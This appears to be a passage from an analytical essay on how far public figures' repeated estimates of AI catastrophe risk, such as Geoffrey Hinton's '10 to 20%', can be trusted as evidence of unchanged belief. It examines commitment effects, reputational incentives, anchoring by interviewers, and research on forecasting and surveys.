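Rounding to the nearest ten percentage points can hide larger proportional changes when the probability is small. Someone could keep saying 10% while their estimate tripled from 5% to 15%, whereas someone who keeps saying 20% could only have moved between 15% and 25%. An answer of "below 1%", like the one from the developer of 15.ai, has no lower limit above zero, so the underlying estimate could rise tenfold, from 0.05% to 0.5%, without the answer changing.

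This weakens the evidence from a repeat even when nobody feels pressure to be consistent. In the invented example, 30 of the 100 people whose belief had changed moved too little to alter their rounded figure. If they had given ranges as wide as Hinton's, 60 might have moved too little to alter their answer. With no pressure on anyone, the likelihood ratio would then be 0.9 ÷ 0.6, or 1.5, and a repeat would raise the probability that a belief was unchanged from 50% to only 60%.

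Someone may also state a range when their actual belief falls outside it. Hinton calls these numbers gut feelings, but he told The Guardian in October 2026 that "the point of giving numbers is to say this is a serious risk," in an interview quoted in Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a ‘Corrupt, Senile Felon’*. Infobae also reports him saying that we don't know how serious it is.

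If that is the purpose of the number, Hinton is using "10 to 20%" much as other people use the word "serious". He would have little reason to replace it if his gut feeling moved from 12% to 30%, because 30% is serious too. Mostaque described his 50% as a coin toss, which could mean that he weighed the arguments and found them equal, or that he had no idea. If he had no idea, he could also keep saying 50% after almost any news.

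Hinton's number still excludes some beliefs. In Vienna he contrasted himself with deniers who say 0% and prophets of doom who say 99%, and on Newsnight he rejected 1%. It would be strange for him to keep saying "10 to 20%" if he had come to think that the danger had almost disappeared or that almost nothing could prevent it.

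## Does stating a number in public make people stick to it?

In the invented example, half of the people whose estimates had noticeably changed kept giving the old one to stay consistent. Some of the pressure to do so may come from the commitment effect, the tendency to hold to a position because one has already stated it. This effect could influence a speaker even if nobody else remembered her first answer.

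### How a stated number could take hold

Suppose a researcher with only a loose sense that AI risk is serious tells a journalist in 2023 that her p(doom) is 15%. Afterwards she remembers the number more easily than her reasons for it. When she later asks herself what she thinks about AI risk, she recalls "15%" as a fact about herself.

The economists Falk and Zimmermann (2011), in *Preferences for Consistency*, allow for something similar. In one version of their model, people recall their past actions better than the information they had at the time, so they judge their own character by what they did. They like to think of themselves as firm-minded, and consistent answers seem to show that they are. Someone who has picked one of two answers and then learns something that counts against it will keep the old answer if:

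α × β ≥ 1 − 2l

Here l is the probability she now gives to her old answer being right, β is how much she values looking firm-minded relative to being right, and α is the share of people who know their own minds. The right-hand side is what she expects to lose by sticking to her old answer. If half of people know their own minds and she now gives her old answer a 40% chance, she sticks to it as long as she values looking firm-minded at least 0.4 times as much as being right. If she gives it only a 10% chance, she must value looking firm-minded at least 1.6 times as much. So the model predicts that people can stick to an answer despite mild contrary evidence but tend to abandon it when the evidence is strong.

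A stated position can also affect how people read later evidence. Rabin and Schrag (1999), in *First Impressions Matter*, model people who sometimes mistake evidence against their view for evidence in its favour. Such people become overconfident and can end up nearly certain of something false, even after unlimited evidence. For example, if someone reads ten news stories that support her view and ten that oppose it, and misreads half of the opposing ones as support, she will count fifteen stories for her view and five against.

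A figure like 15% is especially easy to support. A serious AI accident is consistent with the risk being real, and a quiet year is consistent with catastrophe being unlikely. If the researcher takes both as signs that she was about right, she can follow the news closely for three years without changing her estimate. When she then says 15% again, the match with her earlier answer may feel like confirmation. But if she based the second answer on the first, the match is not evidence about the risk.

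### Sticking to a correct answer

Deutsch and Gerard (1955), in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, tested whether writing an answer down helps people resist a group. They gave 101 psychology students at New York University the easy task of saying which of three lines matched a given line. Before answering, each student learned what three other people had supposedly said. Each student did two series of 18 judgments. In each series, the others all gave the same plainly wrong answer 12 times, so a student could follow the group into error up to 24 times.

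In the face-to-face version, accomplices sat in the room and spoke their answers aloud. In the anonymous version, partitions separated the students, and lights on a panel showed answers the experimenters had made up. Some students wrote down their own judgment before they learned the others' answers.

| What the student wrote down first | Average errors, face to face | Average errors, anonymous |
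|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.08 | 5.92 |
| Judgment on a pad, erased after each trial | No such group | 3.90 |
| Judgment on an unsigned sheet, thrown away later | 1.67 | 1.37 |
| Judgment on a signed sheet, handed to the experimenter | 2.52 | 1.38 |

In the anonymous version, writing on a signed sheet cut the errors by about three quarters, and writing on the erasable pad cut them by a third. The pad group knew that nobody else would see their answers, so at least some of the effect doesn't need an audience. People who signed their sheet and handed it in were no more likely to stick to their answers than people who wrote on a sheet they would throw away. Deutsch and Gerard suspected that students with unsigned sheets still felt that someone might look. If so, only the erasable pad was a truly private commitment.

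Students made more errors when they judged the lines from memory, but this difference shrank or disappeared among those who had written their judgments down. Writing a judgment down therefore seems to make people stick to it even when they are uncertain, as everyone is about AI catastrophe.

However, the students who stuck to their answers were right to, because the group was wrong. Deutsch and Gerard saw the result as a sign that groups could use commitment to protect independent thinking. The experiment doesn't show whether people who commit to an answer also resist good information.

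### Sticking to a bad guess

Falk and Zimmermann tested this by asking 54 people, mostly undergraduates in Bonn, to estimate the number of peas in a bowl. There were 3,000, and an accurate estimate earned €10. One group of 28 wrote down an estimate, which the experimenter recorded. They then learned that an earlier group's average guess was 2,615 and that such averages are often close to the truth. The other 26 looked at the bowl for about as long but gave no estimate until they got the same hint.

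About 54% of the people who had not yet given an estimate ended up within 300 peas of the hint, 2,615, compared with about 28% of those who had. The final estimates of those who had already given one were also 512 peas further from the truth on average. They had little reason to trust their first guesses over the hint, since only 5 of the 28 had started closer to the truth than the hint was.

With so few people, the size of the effect is very uncertain. If commitment made no difference to how closely people followed the hint, a gap this large would still turn up by chance almost 7% of the time according to one statistical test, and less than 2% according to another. The evidence that commitment reduced accuracy is stronger, because a loss this large would turn up by chance less than 3% of the time according to both tests. In a later article, *Information Processing and Commitment* (2018),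 the same economists again found that people who wrote down an initial estimate before getting more information were less accurate, which they attributed to an internal desire to act consistently.

Even a casual answer can influence what people do later. In another of the 2011 experiments, Falk and Zimmermann gave 64 students €15 each and asked how much they wanted to donate to charity. Half of them had already said, in the middle of a survey, what they would give if someone asked. This group had named €4.27 on average and donated €5.38, while the other students donated €7.63. Nearly two thirds of the first group gave exactly the amount they had named. Some would have done so anyway, because people can predict their own behaviour, but the lower average suggests that the earlier answer reduced donations. Hinton's description of his 10–20% as a "wild guess" therefore doesn't mean that he would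 find it easy to drop.

### How well have these results held up?

Survey researchers who ask for someone's opinion before and after showing her an argument have good reason to worry that she might stick to her first answer, making the argument look weaker than it is. In *Increasing Precision in Survey Experiments Without Introducing Bias*, Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021) tested this by comparing designs in six studies, and found that asking the same people more than once introduced "little to no bias".

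A larger test produced partly different results. *New Evidence and Design Considerations for Repeated Measure Experiments in Survey Research* varied the design of six classic political science experiments among 13,163 American adults. The treatments consistently had less effect on people who answered more than once, but the average difference was small.

Neither project repeated the line or pea experiments, so those results could still be too large or too small. Together, the surveys suggest that the commitment effect is real but that giving an answer once doesn't stop most people from changing it later. The surveys probably understate the effect on public figures, since an anonymous respondent may not care much about a policy question or even remember her earlier answer.

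A small average effect can also produce different numbers of misleading repeats. Suppose that 70 people would each have moved from 15% to 25%, and that commitment reduces their average movement by a tenth. Seven of them might not move at all and keep saying 15%, or all 70 might move nine points instead of ten, in which case nobody repeats the old number. If seven people don't move, and 30 others repeat their number because they changed too little to alter it, the likelihood ratio in the invented example is 0.9 ÷ 0.37, or about 2.4. A repeat would then raise the probability that a belief was unchanged from 50% to 71%. If half of the 70 kept the old number, a repeat would raise it only to 58%.

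### A frozen report or a frozen belief?

Suppose the researcher still says 15%, but the evidence since 2023 would have led her to 40% if she had never given a number. If commitment has changed only what she says, she privately believes 40% and her repeated 15% misleads us. If it has also affected what she believes, she reads each new piece of evidence as roughly what she expected and sincerely believes 15%. Her repeated estimate then reports her belief accurately, but it doesn't show that the belief held up against the new evidence, because her commitment kept that evidence from changing her mind.

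The invented example of 200 speakers can illustrate both cases. In the original version, 35 people have a noticeably new belief but keep giving the old number. In the alternative, commitment stops those 35 from changing their belief. Everything else stays the same, including the assumption that half of the 100 people who were steady all along reconsidered the question.

| | Commitment freezes the report | Commitment freezes the belief |
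|---|---|---|
| People who repeat their number | 155 | 155 |
| Of these, people whose belief is unchanged | 90 (58%) | 125 (81%) |
| Of these, people who reconsidered and kept their view | 45 (29%) | 45 (29%) |

Stating a number in public may make people keep the belief behind it, or it may only make them keep repeating the number. The public record would look the same either way. If people keep the belief, repeated numbers are much better evidence of what they think, but no better evidence that they re-examined their beliefs and kept them. Showing that the speakers are sincere therefore isn't enough to show that concern about AI has survived three years of evidence.

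The experiments don't show which kind of freezing is more common. In the line experiment, the students could probably see the right answer all along, so writing it down may mainly have affected what they were willing to say. The pea estimates look more like beliefs, because people lost money by giving a number they thought was wrong. But the committed group's extra error cost them only around €1.50 each, and some may have accepted that loss to avoid contradicting an estimate the experimenter had just recorded.

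Repeating a number could also make someone more certain of it, and so less likely to change it. Chan, Charness and colleagues (2025), in *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating*, showed university students a grid of black and white squares for either a quarter of a second or up to 30 seconds. The students then estimated the chance that a randomly chosen square was white, received a hint of known reliability and estimated again. After the longer view, they were more confident and adjusted their estimates less than they should have. The experiment didn't involve public commitment, however, and many people who give a p(doom) say they are unsure of it. If they mean it, this effect should be weaker for them.

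### From peas to human extinction

Most of these experiments used students, who had little or nothing at stake and answered questions with known answers. They also had only minutes between their first answer and the chance to change it, whereas a public figure may have had three years and dozens of interviews.

Commitment could have a stronger effect on estimates of AI risk because nobody knows the right answer. The hint about the peas clearly pointed to a particular number, whereas informed people disagree about whether a given piece of AI news should raise or lower p(doom), so a committed person has more room to interpret the news as support for her earlier estimate. But ambiguous news also gives a fair-minded person less reason to change her estimate, so more of the repeated estimates would be honest.

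Higher stakes could also make people either more or less willing to revise a number they have stated. Someone who thinks human survival is at risk has a better reason to get the answer right than someone who might win €10. But she may also worry about looking inconsistent. Falk and Zimmermann (2017), in *Consistency as a Signal of Skills*, found that people take consistency in others as a sign of ability.

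Falk and Zimmermann's 2011 model applies when the right answer stays the same. They point out that if everyone knows the circumstances have changed, a person who sticks to her old answer may look rigid. AI systems changed a great deal between 2023 and 2026, so a speaker who wants to revise her number has an unusually good excuse. This should weaken the tendency to stick to a public number, but only for people who have noticed that their view has changed.

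Commitment therefore probably leads some people to keep giving a p(doom) figure they no longer believe, but we can't tell from these experiments what share of people would do this. A quarter and three quarters are both consistent with the results.

### Are people who revise for a living different?

Forecasters are a closer comparison than students, because they give probabilities for real events and have to decide whether to revise them when news arrives. Expertise alone doesn't seem to stop them from sticking to an estimate they have stated. Tetlock and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting tournaments*, describe how forecasters commonly defend a failed prediction by saying that the event almost happened or that it will still happen later. Either defence can be true, but using them for every failure is suspicious, because then no outcome could count against the forecaster.

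Someone with a p(doom) hardly needs such defences. Suppose that in 2023 she put the chance of human extinction by 2050 at 15%. If the risk is the same every year, her estimate implied about a 98% chance that humanity would still be here in 2026. Our survival so far barely tests that estimate, so she can keep it without having to explain a failed prediction.

Practice does seem to help when forecasters get regular feedback. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Small steps to accuracy*, studied 515 people who forecast geopolitical events in a tournament between 2011 and 2015. The 481 questions typically stayed open for about three months, and participants could change their forecasts whenever they liked. The organisers scored them with the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is:

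Brier score = 2 × (1 − probability given to the correct answer)²

A lower score is better, and forecasters get their best expected score by stating their true beliefs. The most accurate forecasters made frequent, small changes to their forecasts. An untrained forecaster with average habits would score about 0.36. If her other habits stayed average, the model predicted a score of 0.33 with about 2.8 forecasts per question and 0.39 with only 1.1.

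Forecasters in the tournament sometimes re-entered the same number, which resembles a public figure repeating her p(doom). These repeats made up 19% of the average participant's forecasts. People who repeated numbers more often were slightly less accurate, after the researchers controlled for how often and how far they changed their forecasts. But the difference was small, and it was no longer clear after controlling for intelligence and thinking style as well. It also didn't appear among superforecasters, the top 2% of performers in each season. People who updated often also tended to re-enter numbers often, presumably because they kept returning to the questions. So a repeated number in the tournament was not a reliable sign that a forecaster was unwilling to change their mind.

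When the forecasters did change their numbers, they also showed little sign of changing them too little. Atanasov and colleagues recalculated everyone's scores as if each change had been larger or smaller. Making the changes 20–30% larger improved the average score by only 0.3%. If people had been sticking strongly to their past forecasts, larger changes should have helped more. However, this test can't detect changes that people never made.

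Training can also change how people update their forecasts. According to Scientific American, the researchers gave a random half of the participants an hour of training. Those participants then changed their forecasts more often and in smaller steps than the untrained group, and were more accurate.

This supports the view that people who revise in public for a living are less subject to the commitment effect, but tournament forecasters had advantages that people estimating p(doom) don't. Their questions had clear answers, usually within months, and they could see their scores and rankings. Nobody will score Hinton's or Musk's estimates of the risk of human extinction. A careful forecaster's small changes also wouldn't show if she only ever gave a range like 10–20%.

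Some speakers, such as Hendrycks, have revised their numbers, and Hinton has publicly shortened his AI timelines. A general reluctance to contradict himself therefore doesn't explain his steady 10–20% very well. He could still be committed to that number, because almost nothing that happens can show it was wrong, whereas each year brings new evidence about when AI will arrive.

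## What does a public figure lose or gain by changing the number?

Suppose the researcher who said 15% in 2023 knows that she now believes 40%. When a journalist asks for her p(doom), she thinks about the likely headline, her employer and the colleagues who have quoted her, and she says 15% again. An earlier answer can influence people without their noticing, but she is repeating hers on purpose. How often speakers do this depends on what they expect to lose by giving a new number.

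### How audiences judge people who change position

A speaker who changes position may look unprincipled. In *Hypocritical Flip-Flop, or Courageous Evolution?*, Kreps, Laurin and Merritt (2017) studied how people react to leaders who change their minds. The University of Utah describes scenarios in which politicians reversed a moral or pragmatic stance on the death penalty or same-sex marriage. Participants saw those who reversed a moral stance as hypocritical rather than brave, and as less effective and less worthy of support. Kreps said a moral stance made leaders look inspiring at first, but they "end up looking worse if they change their minds".

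Someone who changes a probability because of new evidence should look more like the pragmatic politician, since a probability isn't a moral stance. But listeners may still hear it as one. Hinton says in a documentary that he has a duty to speak out and must stake his whole reputation on it, according to the Greek news site iefimerida.gr. If he cut his estimate to 5%, some people might feel he was deserting a cause. This is a guess, because Kreps and colleagues studied opinions about policy, not probabilities.

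Refusing to change can also hurt a speaker's reputation. *The self-presentational consequences of upholding one's stance in spite of the evidence* (John, Jeong and colleagues, 2019) examined a contest in which entrepreneurs pitched to investors. The entrepreneurs tended not to back down when evidence went against them, although investors were more impressed by those who did. In later experiments, observers saw people who refused to back down as confident but unintelligent, and this affected whether the observers would invest in them or hire them. So a revision can raise a speaker's standing. John and colleagues also found that people could predict these reactions but still didn't back down, because they wanted to save face.

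These results warrant some caution because Harvard later revoked the tenure of one of the four authors, Francesca Gino, after an inquiry found research misconduct in other papers of hers. She disputes the finding.

If both sets of results are right, how an audience judges a change of position may depend largely on whether it can see that the old position was wrong. In the studies by John and colleagues, there was evidence against the old position, so sticking to it looked foolish. Nobody can show that 15% was the wrong p(doom) in 2023, so a speaker who sticks to that number doesn't look foolish, and one who revises it probably gets less credit for facing the facts than the entrepreneurs did.

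Giving reasons may help a public figure who changes her number. Fritz (2023), in *Understanding the Dangers of Mind Changes in Political Leadership*, argues that studies of political reversals leave out the details people normally use to tell a real change of mind from pandering. *Which of the following two people is more of a hypocrite?*, a blog post from the psychologists' society SPSP, advises people who contradict themselves to describe the compelling arguments they came across. A public figure can do this in a long podcast, but she can't make newspapers print the arguments next to the new number.

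### Do professional forecasters revise too slowly?

Economists have looked for the same reluctance in professional forecasters. In 1987, William Nordhaus proposed a way to detect it without knowing what a forecaster privately believes. An efficient forecast already reflects everything the forecaster knows, so nobody should be able to predict which way she will revise it. This is the same principle as Yudkowsky's conservation of expected evidence.

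The test checks whether earlier revisions predict later ones:

next revision = a + b × last revision + effect of new information

For an efficient forecaster, a and b are both zero. If b is positive, increases tend to follow increases and cuts tend to follow cuts, which suggests she is releasing old news gradually.

Suppose an accident moves a researcher's belief from 15% to 35%, and nothing else happens. She doesn't want to look erratic, so at each interview she closes a quarter of the remaining gap between her public figure and her belief. Her next four answers are 20%, 23.75%, 26.6% and 28.7%. Each revision is three quarters of the one before, so b is 0.75. An economist could work out from this pattern that she was holding back, even without knowing that she believed 35%. Nordhaus applied tests of this kind to published economic forecasts and found that revisions were often predictable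 in this way.

A public figure may avoid changing the number partly to protect their reputation. In a 1996 model by Tilman Ehrbeck and Robert Waldmann, clients see the pattern of someone's forecasts before they learn the outcome, and can infer something about her ability from it. If able forecasters have good information early, they need only small revisions later. A less able forecaster who discovers that her first forecast was poor can then look better by revising it too little, though this makes her forecasts less accurate.

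Ehrbeck and Waldmann tested the idea on professional forecasts of interest rates. If forecasters were imitating their able colleagues, their biases should have resembled the habits of the most accurate forecasters, but they resembled those of the least accurate. This counted against the reputational models and fitted psychological explanations better.

So even when revisions are too small, we shouldn't assume that the forecaster is protecting her reputation. But that motive could be stronger for people who state a p(doom). Clients of interest-rate forecasters soon learn what the rate was and can drop the forecasters who were wrong. An audience can't check forecasts of human extinction this way, so it has little to judge a speaker by except her reasoning and consistency.

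### Why the test doesn't work on p(doom)

We need at least three statements to compare one revision with the next, and three give only one pair of revisions. If an efficient forecaster is equally likely to move up or down, both of her revisions will go the same way half the time, so we learn almost nothing from one pair. Distinguishing a b of 0.5 from zero takes roughly 16 pairs, or 18 statements from the same person about the same event. Hinton has published too few answers, and they concern several different events and periods.

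Pooling many speakers doesn't solve the problem. Forty people with three statements each would provide 40 pairs of successive changes, but they would all be reacting to much the same news. If AI safety had two bad years in a row, most of them might raise their estimates twice for good reasons.

The test also can't show whether someone who never revises her public estimate is hiding a changed belief. Her revisions are all zero whether she has had no reason to change her mind or has been hiding a new belief for three years, so there is no pattern to find.

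Suppose a researcher said in 2023 that there was a 15% chance of human extinction by 2050, with the same risk every year. Now that three years have passed safely, her estimate for the remaining period should be about 13.5%. If extinction had happened, nobody would be around to record her revision to 100%. We therefore see only the small downward revisions, and even an efficient forecaster's estimates would seem to drift down predictably. If she still says exactly 15% for 2050, she thinks the risk in each remaining year is slightly higher than she did before.

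### Huang and Hinton

In September 2026, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, attacked Hinton's figure on the journalist Ezra Klein's podcast. "That 10 percent chance is not grounded on science," he said, as quoted in *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026). He added that a prediction doesn't become scientific because a scientist makes it. He called such predictions "hurtful" and thought they might scare young people away from college by making them fear for their job prospects.

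*'Don't ship the product'* (Dina, 2026) reports that Huang also told Klein it was irresponsible of Hinton to talk this way, and brought up Hinton's earlier advice to stop training radiologists. On another podcast, covered in TechSpot's *Jensen Huang says relentless negativity around AI is hurting society*, Huang argued that pessimism discourages the investments that would make AI safer.

Huang regards AI safety as an engineering problem and doesn't deny that AI systems can be dangerous. After the attack on Hugging Face, he said testers must isolate agents properly and developers must tell the agents which methods are off limits. Dina quotes him as saying that if labs can't contain their experiments, "we have to shut the labs down". But he told CBS News there was a 0% chance of the world ending in 2030, according to HotNews.ro's *CEO-ul Nvidia respinge „scenariile apocaliptice exagerate” privind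 AI și face un apel*.

Hinton admits that he hasn't calculated his number. He told CNN in August that estimates like his are a "wild guess" because there isn't enough evidence for precise probabilities. According to Common Dreams, he told The Guardian that he gives numbers to show that the risk is serious, and that nobody would get on a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. He thinks AI needs particular caution because people won't get a second chance if it takes over. As for Huang, Hinton told NDTV Profit that people who see no chance of damage have "a large financial interest" in not slowing AI down.

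Neither Hinton nor Huang thinks that research produced the 10%. They disagree about whether someone without a calculation should give a number. Huang's objection is reasonable if listeners take the figure for a measurement, but it applies equally to his own 0%, which is a very confident forecast with no published calculation behind it. Hinton's 10% for the next decade, spread evenly over the years, implies a risk of about 4% in the first four. Even if nobody can measure this risk, that doesn't justify lowering the estimate to zero.

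The quarrel with Huang has probably made it harder for Hinton to change his figure. If he lowered it to 5%, Huang could cite the old figure, along with the prediction about radiologists, as something Hinton got wrong. If he raised it to 30%, he would look even more like the alarmist Huang describes. If he repeats 10–20%, he can reuse a defence he has already given.

### How a warning can stay fixed while belief moves

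Hinton's bus comparison helps explain how someone could sincerely repeat a number that no longer matches their belief. Most people would refuse to board at a 10% risk. They would also refuse at 5% or 40%, so a new estimate within that range wouldn't change the advice.

Similarly, weather forecasters may leave a storm warning unchanged when their estimate of the wind speed rises from 90 to 110 kilometres an hour, because people should stay indoors either way.

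Changing the number could make the warning less effective. If Hinton went from 10% to 7%, reporters would ask what had made him more hopeful, and many readers would take the change as good news, even though a 7% risk is still serious enough to act on. If he went up to 30%, much of the coverage would be about why he had changed his mind rather than what governments should do. A speaker who cares most about the advice can avoid both problems by keeping the number the same.

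Repeating an old number needn't be dishonest. A listener who hears "10 to 20%" from Hinton and concludes that he sees a serious risk has understood him correctly, but the repetition doesn't prove that his estimate is the same as it was in 2024.

A repeated warning can still be good evidence that the speaker thinks a warning is needed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 speakers still put the risk above 5%, while another 100 have dropped below 1%. In the first group, 80 repeat their old figure, including some whose estimate has doubled or halved. In the second group, only 10 repeat it, perhaps because their jobs depend on the cause. A repeat is then eight times as likely from someone who still puts the risk above 5%, so it raises the probability that the speaker is in that group from 50% to 89%. A repeated figure can therefore be strong evidence that someone is still worried but weak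 evidence of exactly how worried they are.

### Who pays for going up, and who pays for going down?

An executive probably has more to lose by raising the number. Huang told Klein that companies that ship unsafe products face civil and possibly criminal liability. If a chief executive said 10% in 2023 and 30% in 2026 while still releasing stronger models, lawyers and regulators could use those statements against him. He might also upset the government. Trump has called fears about AI a hoax, and Hinton told NDTV Profit that many companies are "very scared of alienating Trump".

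But a higher figure might also help to sell shares. NDTV's *You Have A Tiger Cub For A Pet* reports that the investor Michael Burry has suggested AI leaders use frightening theories about their systems' power to push up valuations before their companies go public. Hubinger faced a similar suspicion when he put the risk above 10% before Anthropic's listing. Even if Burry is wrong about the motive, an executive who expects this accusation has another reason not to announce an increase just before a share sale. Lowering the figure would also look self-serving, because it would reassure customers and investors.

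A researcher who has campaigned for regulation would probably find a lower figure harder to announce than a higher one. Opponents could present a fall from 20% to 8% as a retreat, and allies might worry about losing the argument in parliament. But she might also gain some respect for following the evidence, especially from people who had thought her too gloomy. A higher figure would please many of her allies, but she might lose moderate readers, who could decide she was an alarmist.

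These differences affect which changes in belief a repeated estimate might hide. As a made-up example, suppose the private estimates of 100 executives have moved noticeably, half of them up and half down. If 35 of the executives whose estimates rose and 15 of those whose estimates fell keep giving their old number, 70% of the hidden changes are rises. Among campaigners with the opposite pressures, 70% would be falls. A reader who knew what a speaker stood to lose would therefore have some reason to suspect a hidden change in one direction more than the other.

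A public figure may also be reluctant to change her estimate in either direction because any new number brings a round of interviews about why she changed her mind. She might put up with this to report a move from 15% to 40%, but probably not from 15% to 18%. If most public figures think this way, we should expect them to repeat the same number for long periods and occasionally make a large change, which may include several years of smaller changes they never mentioned.

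### Coxon's account of what people say in private

Coxon's claim that executives sound calmer in the press than in private is the most direct testimony that people in AI companies tone down their public statements. In his full resignation post of September 2026, which appears in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, he makes the same claim about senior researchers. He had spent three years researching pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, at OpenAI and Anthropic.

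Coxon was in a position to hear such conversations. He gave up money by resigning two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*, though he still holds equity in OpenAI. He was careful to say that he hadn't personally witnessed Anthropic compromising on safety to stay ahead of its rivals.

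It is still one person's testimony, and Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months. Colleagues who knew he was worried may have been more open with him about their own fears, or may have been more fearful than other employees. He was also trying to persuade other researchers to demand changes, which gave him a reason to stress how many insiders shared his concern.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Hubinger publicly replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic didn't yet have a plan. This reply supports Coxon's general warning, but it doesn't confirm what particular executives say in private. By giving a figure of more than 10%, Hubinger also showed that at least one senior employee was willing to be blunt in public.

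Private fear doesn't prove that a person's public number is false. Someone who believes there is a 15% chance that everyone will die has good reason to be frightened, and could sound terrified in private while still believing the 15% they calmly give on television.

Even if Coxon is right that the public figures are too low, they could be steady because the underlying beliefs are. If an executive privately believed 30% in both 2023 and 2026 but said 15% both times, his repeated figure would correctly suggest that his belief hadn't changed. It would mislead us about that only if the gap between his public and private estimates had changed, for instance because his private estimate had risen from 20% to 40%. Coxon describes such a gap but doesn't say whether it was smaller in 2023.

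## How do interviewers' questions shape the answer?

A speaker who feels no need to defend an old estimate can still repeat it because the interviewer said it first. For instance, Hinton's 10% on Newsnight first came up in the interviewer's question.

### How a number pulls an estimate

Anchoring is the tendency of people's estimates to shift toward a number mentioned beforehand. In its best-known demonstration, described in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1974) asked people to estimate percentages, such as the percentage of United Nations members that are African countries. For each question, they spun a wheel of fortune to get a number between 0 and 100. People said whether the true percentage was higher or lower than that number, then gave their own estimate. On the United Nations question, the median estimate was 25% in the group that got 10 from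 the wheel and 45% in the group that got 65. Tversky and Kahneman think this happens because people start from the first number and adjust it too little.

Later research supports the general anchoring effect. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects* combines 2,601 results and finds an average difference of 0.825 standard deviations between answers given after high and low anchors. The effect stays large after correcting for journals' tendency to publish positive findings. If answers followed a bell curve, the average answer in the high-anchor group would be higher than about 80% of those in the low-anchor group. But results vary a lot between studies, and the effect seems smaller or absent when the anchor is a random number, like the wheel's. Incentives also seem to weaken it, although Tversky and Kahneman had found that paying people for accuracy made no difference.

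The number an interviewer mentions is usually the speaker's own earlier estimate or another expert's, so it may well influence the answer more than a random number from a spun wheel would. It can also be a good reason to change an answer, since hearing that a respected colleague says 10% gives the speaker new information.

In the wheel experiment, starting numbers 55 points apart led to estimates 20 points apart, which is a pull of about 36%. If an interviewer's number had the same pull, then:

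stated estimate = 0.36 × number mentioned + 0.64 × estimate without it

A researcher who would otherwise say 40%, but hears her old estimate of 15% first, would say 31%, which understates her change of mind but doesn't repeat the old number. Someone who would otherwise say 25%, but hears 10% first, would say just under 20%, which still fits within "10 to 20%". So anchoring can hide a moderate change when the estimate is a wide range, but it doesn't easily explain why someone whose estimate has changed a lot would give exactly the old figure.

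### Agreeing to someone else's number

An exact repeat of an earlier estimate is easier to explain if the interviewer only asks the speaker to agree with it. People in the wheel experiment said whether the true number was higher or lower than the wheel's, and then had to give their own estimate. Many interviewers ask only the first kind of question. A speaker who says yes to "Is it more than 10%?" could believe the risk is 11% or 99%.

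Agreeing that a number is reasonable is also weak evidence of the speaker's own estimate. Suppose people call a figure reasonable if it is within a factor of three of their own. Then everyone whose estimate is between about 3% and 30% would accept 10%. A speaker whose estimate had risen from 10% to 25% would be as likely to accept it as one whose estimate had stayed at 10%. The likelihood ratio would be 1, so agreement would not help us distinguish the two cases.

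When an interviewer suggests a figure such as 10%, anchoring shifts the speaker's answer toward it, and perhaps her belief for a while. She can also agree to 10% while still privately thinking 25%. A newspaper can print "10%" next to her name in both cases.

### "Not really, 10% to 20%"

On the BBC's Today programme in December 2024, the interviewer asked Hinton whether he had changed his "one in 10" estimate. The interviewer thus gave him an old number to compare his present view with, instead of asking what his estimate was now.

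Hinton answered "Not really, 10% to 20%". He was saying that his view hadn't changed much, but the top of his range was twice the number in the question. He may have been correcting the interviewer, since he had already said 10–20% to METR that June. Or he may have moved from 10% to around 15% and thought the difference too small to count as a change of mind, although it would raise the odds by about 60%.

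Sajid Javid, a former British chancellor who was also on the programme, then said "you're going up". Hinton replied "If anything", which is very mild agreement. He hadn't said he was going up before Javid stated it.

From this exchange, a reporter could quote "Not really" and say that Hinton's estimate was unchanged, or compare "one in 10" with "10% to 20%" and say that it had risen. The Irish Examiner reported that it had risen. Its opening also included his warning that the technology was changing "much faster" than expected. That warning is better evidence that he had become more worried than the percentages are.

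### What Hinton accepted on Newsnight

In September 2026, Victoria Derbyshire asked Hinton on Newsnight about Hubinger's prediction, and whether he, too, put the risk of AI killing everyone within a decade at "greater than 10%". Her question supplied the outcome, the period and a number, and suggested that the true risk was higher than that number.

Hinton first declined to give an estimate. According to NDTV, he said that humans had never created beings that might soon be smarter than themselves, and that "we don't know what's going to happen". He introduced only one figure himself, 1%, which he rejected as too low. He then said that 10%, Derbyshire's number without the "greater than", seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", and added that nobody really knew how to give a sensible one.

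Derbyshire said to Hinton that he had just said 10% didn't seem an unreasonable estimate of the chance that AI could kill all humans. This was again a statement for him to confirm, and it left out the decade and his remark that nobody knew how to estimate the risk. Hinton said "Yes", and she replied "Wow... oh my God". Newsnight's post on X, which NDTV Profit reproduces, quotes only this last part, so someone who saw the post would have read a plain yes without his earlier doubts.

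The reports also differ on what Hinton accepted. NDTV Profit writes that he found a 10% chance not unreasonable, while NDTV's opening sentence applies the same words to the prediction of more than 10%. He could accept 10% as a reasonable guess without thinking the risk was higher.

His acceptance of this 10% is weak evidence that he was restating his usual range, because he also accepted about 20% when Nicholas Thompson suggested it in July 2025. His answers fit an estimate that stayed somewhere around 10–20%, but they also fit a willingness to accept any figure high enough to count as serious. An interviewer could have tested which explanation was right by offering him 40% or asking what number he would have chosen himself.

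### When survey interviewers mention the old answer

Survey researchers have studied this problem for decades, because they often interview the same people every year. In dependent interviewing, the interviewer reminds people of their earlier answer before asking about the present. The alternative is to ask without the reminder and compare the two answers later.

Interviewers who ask the same question afresh each year tend to record too much change. Suppose 50 of 1,000 workers change occupation in a year. If a tenth of the other 950 describe the same job in different words, another 95 people will seem to have changed, nearly twice as many as really did. Reminding people of last year's answer prevents many of these false changes.

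In *Is that still the same?*, Jäckle and Eckman (2016) compared repeating a question with first reminding people of their earlier answer. They interviewed 1,325 people in Germany by telephone twice, a year apart. In the second interview, some people heard the original questions again without a reminder. The others heard their old answer, followed by one of four questions, such as "Is that still the case?" or "Has that changed?". People reported less change when they were reminded, whichever of the four questions followed. Jäckle and Eckman also checked answers about employment and unemployment benefits against government records, and concluded that "Is that still the case?" gave the most accurate picture of change.

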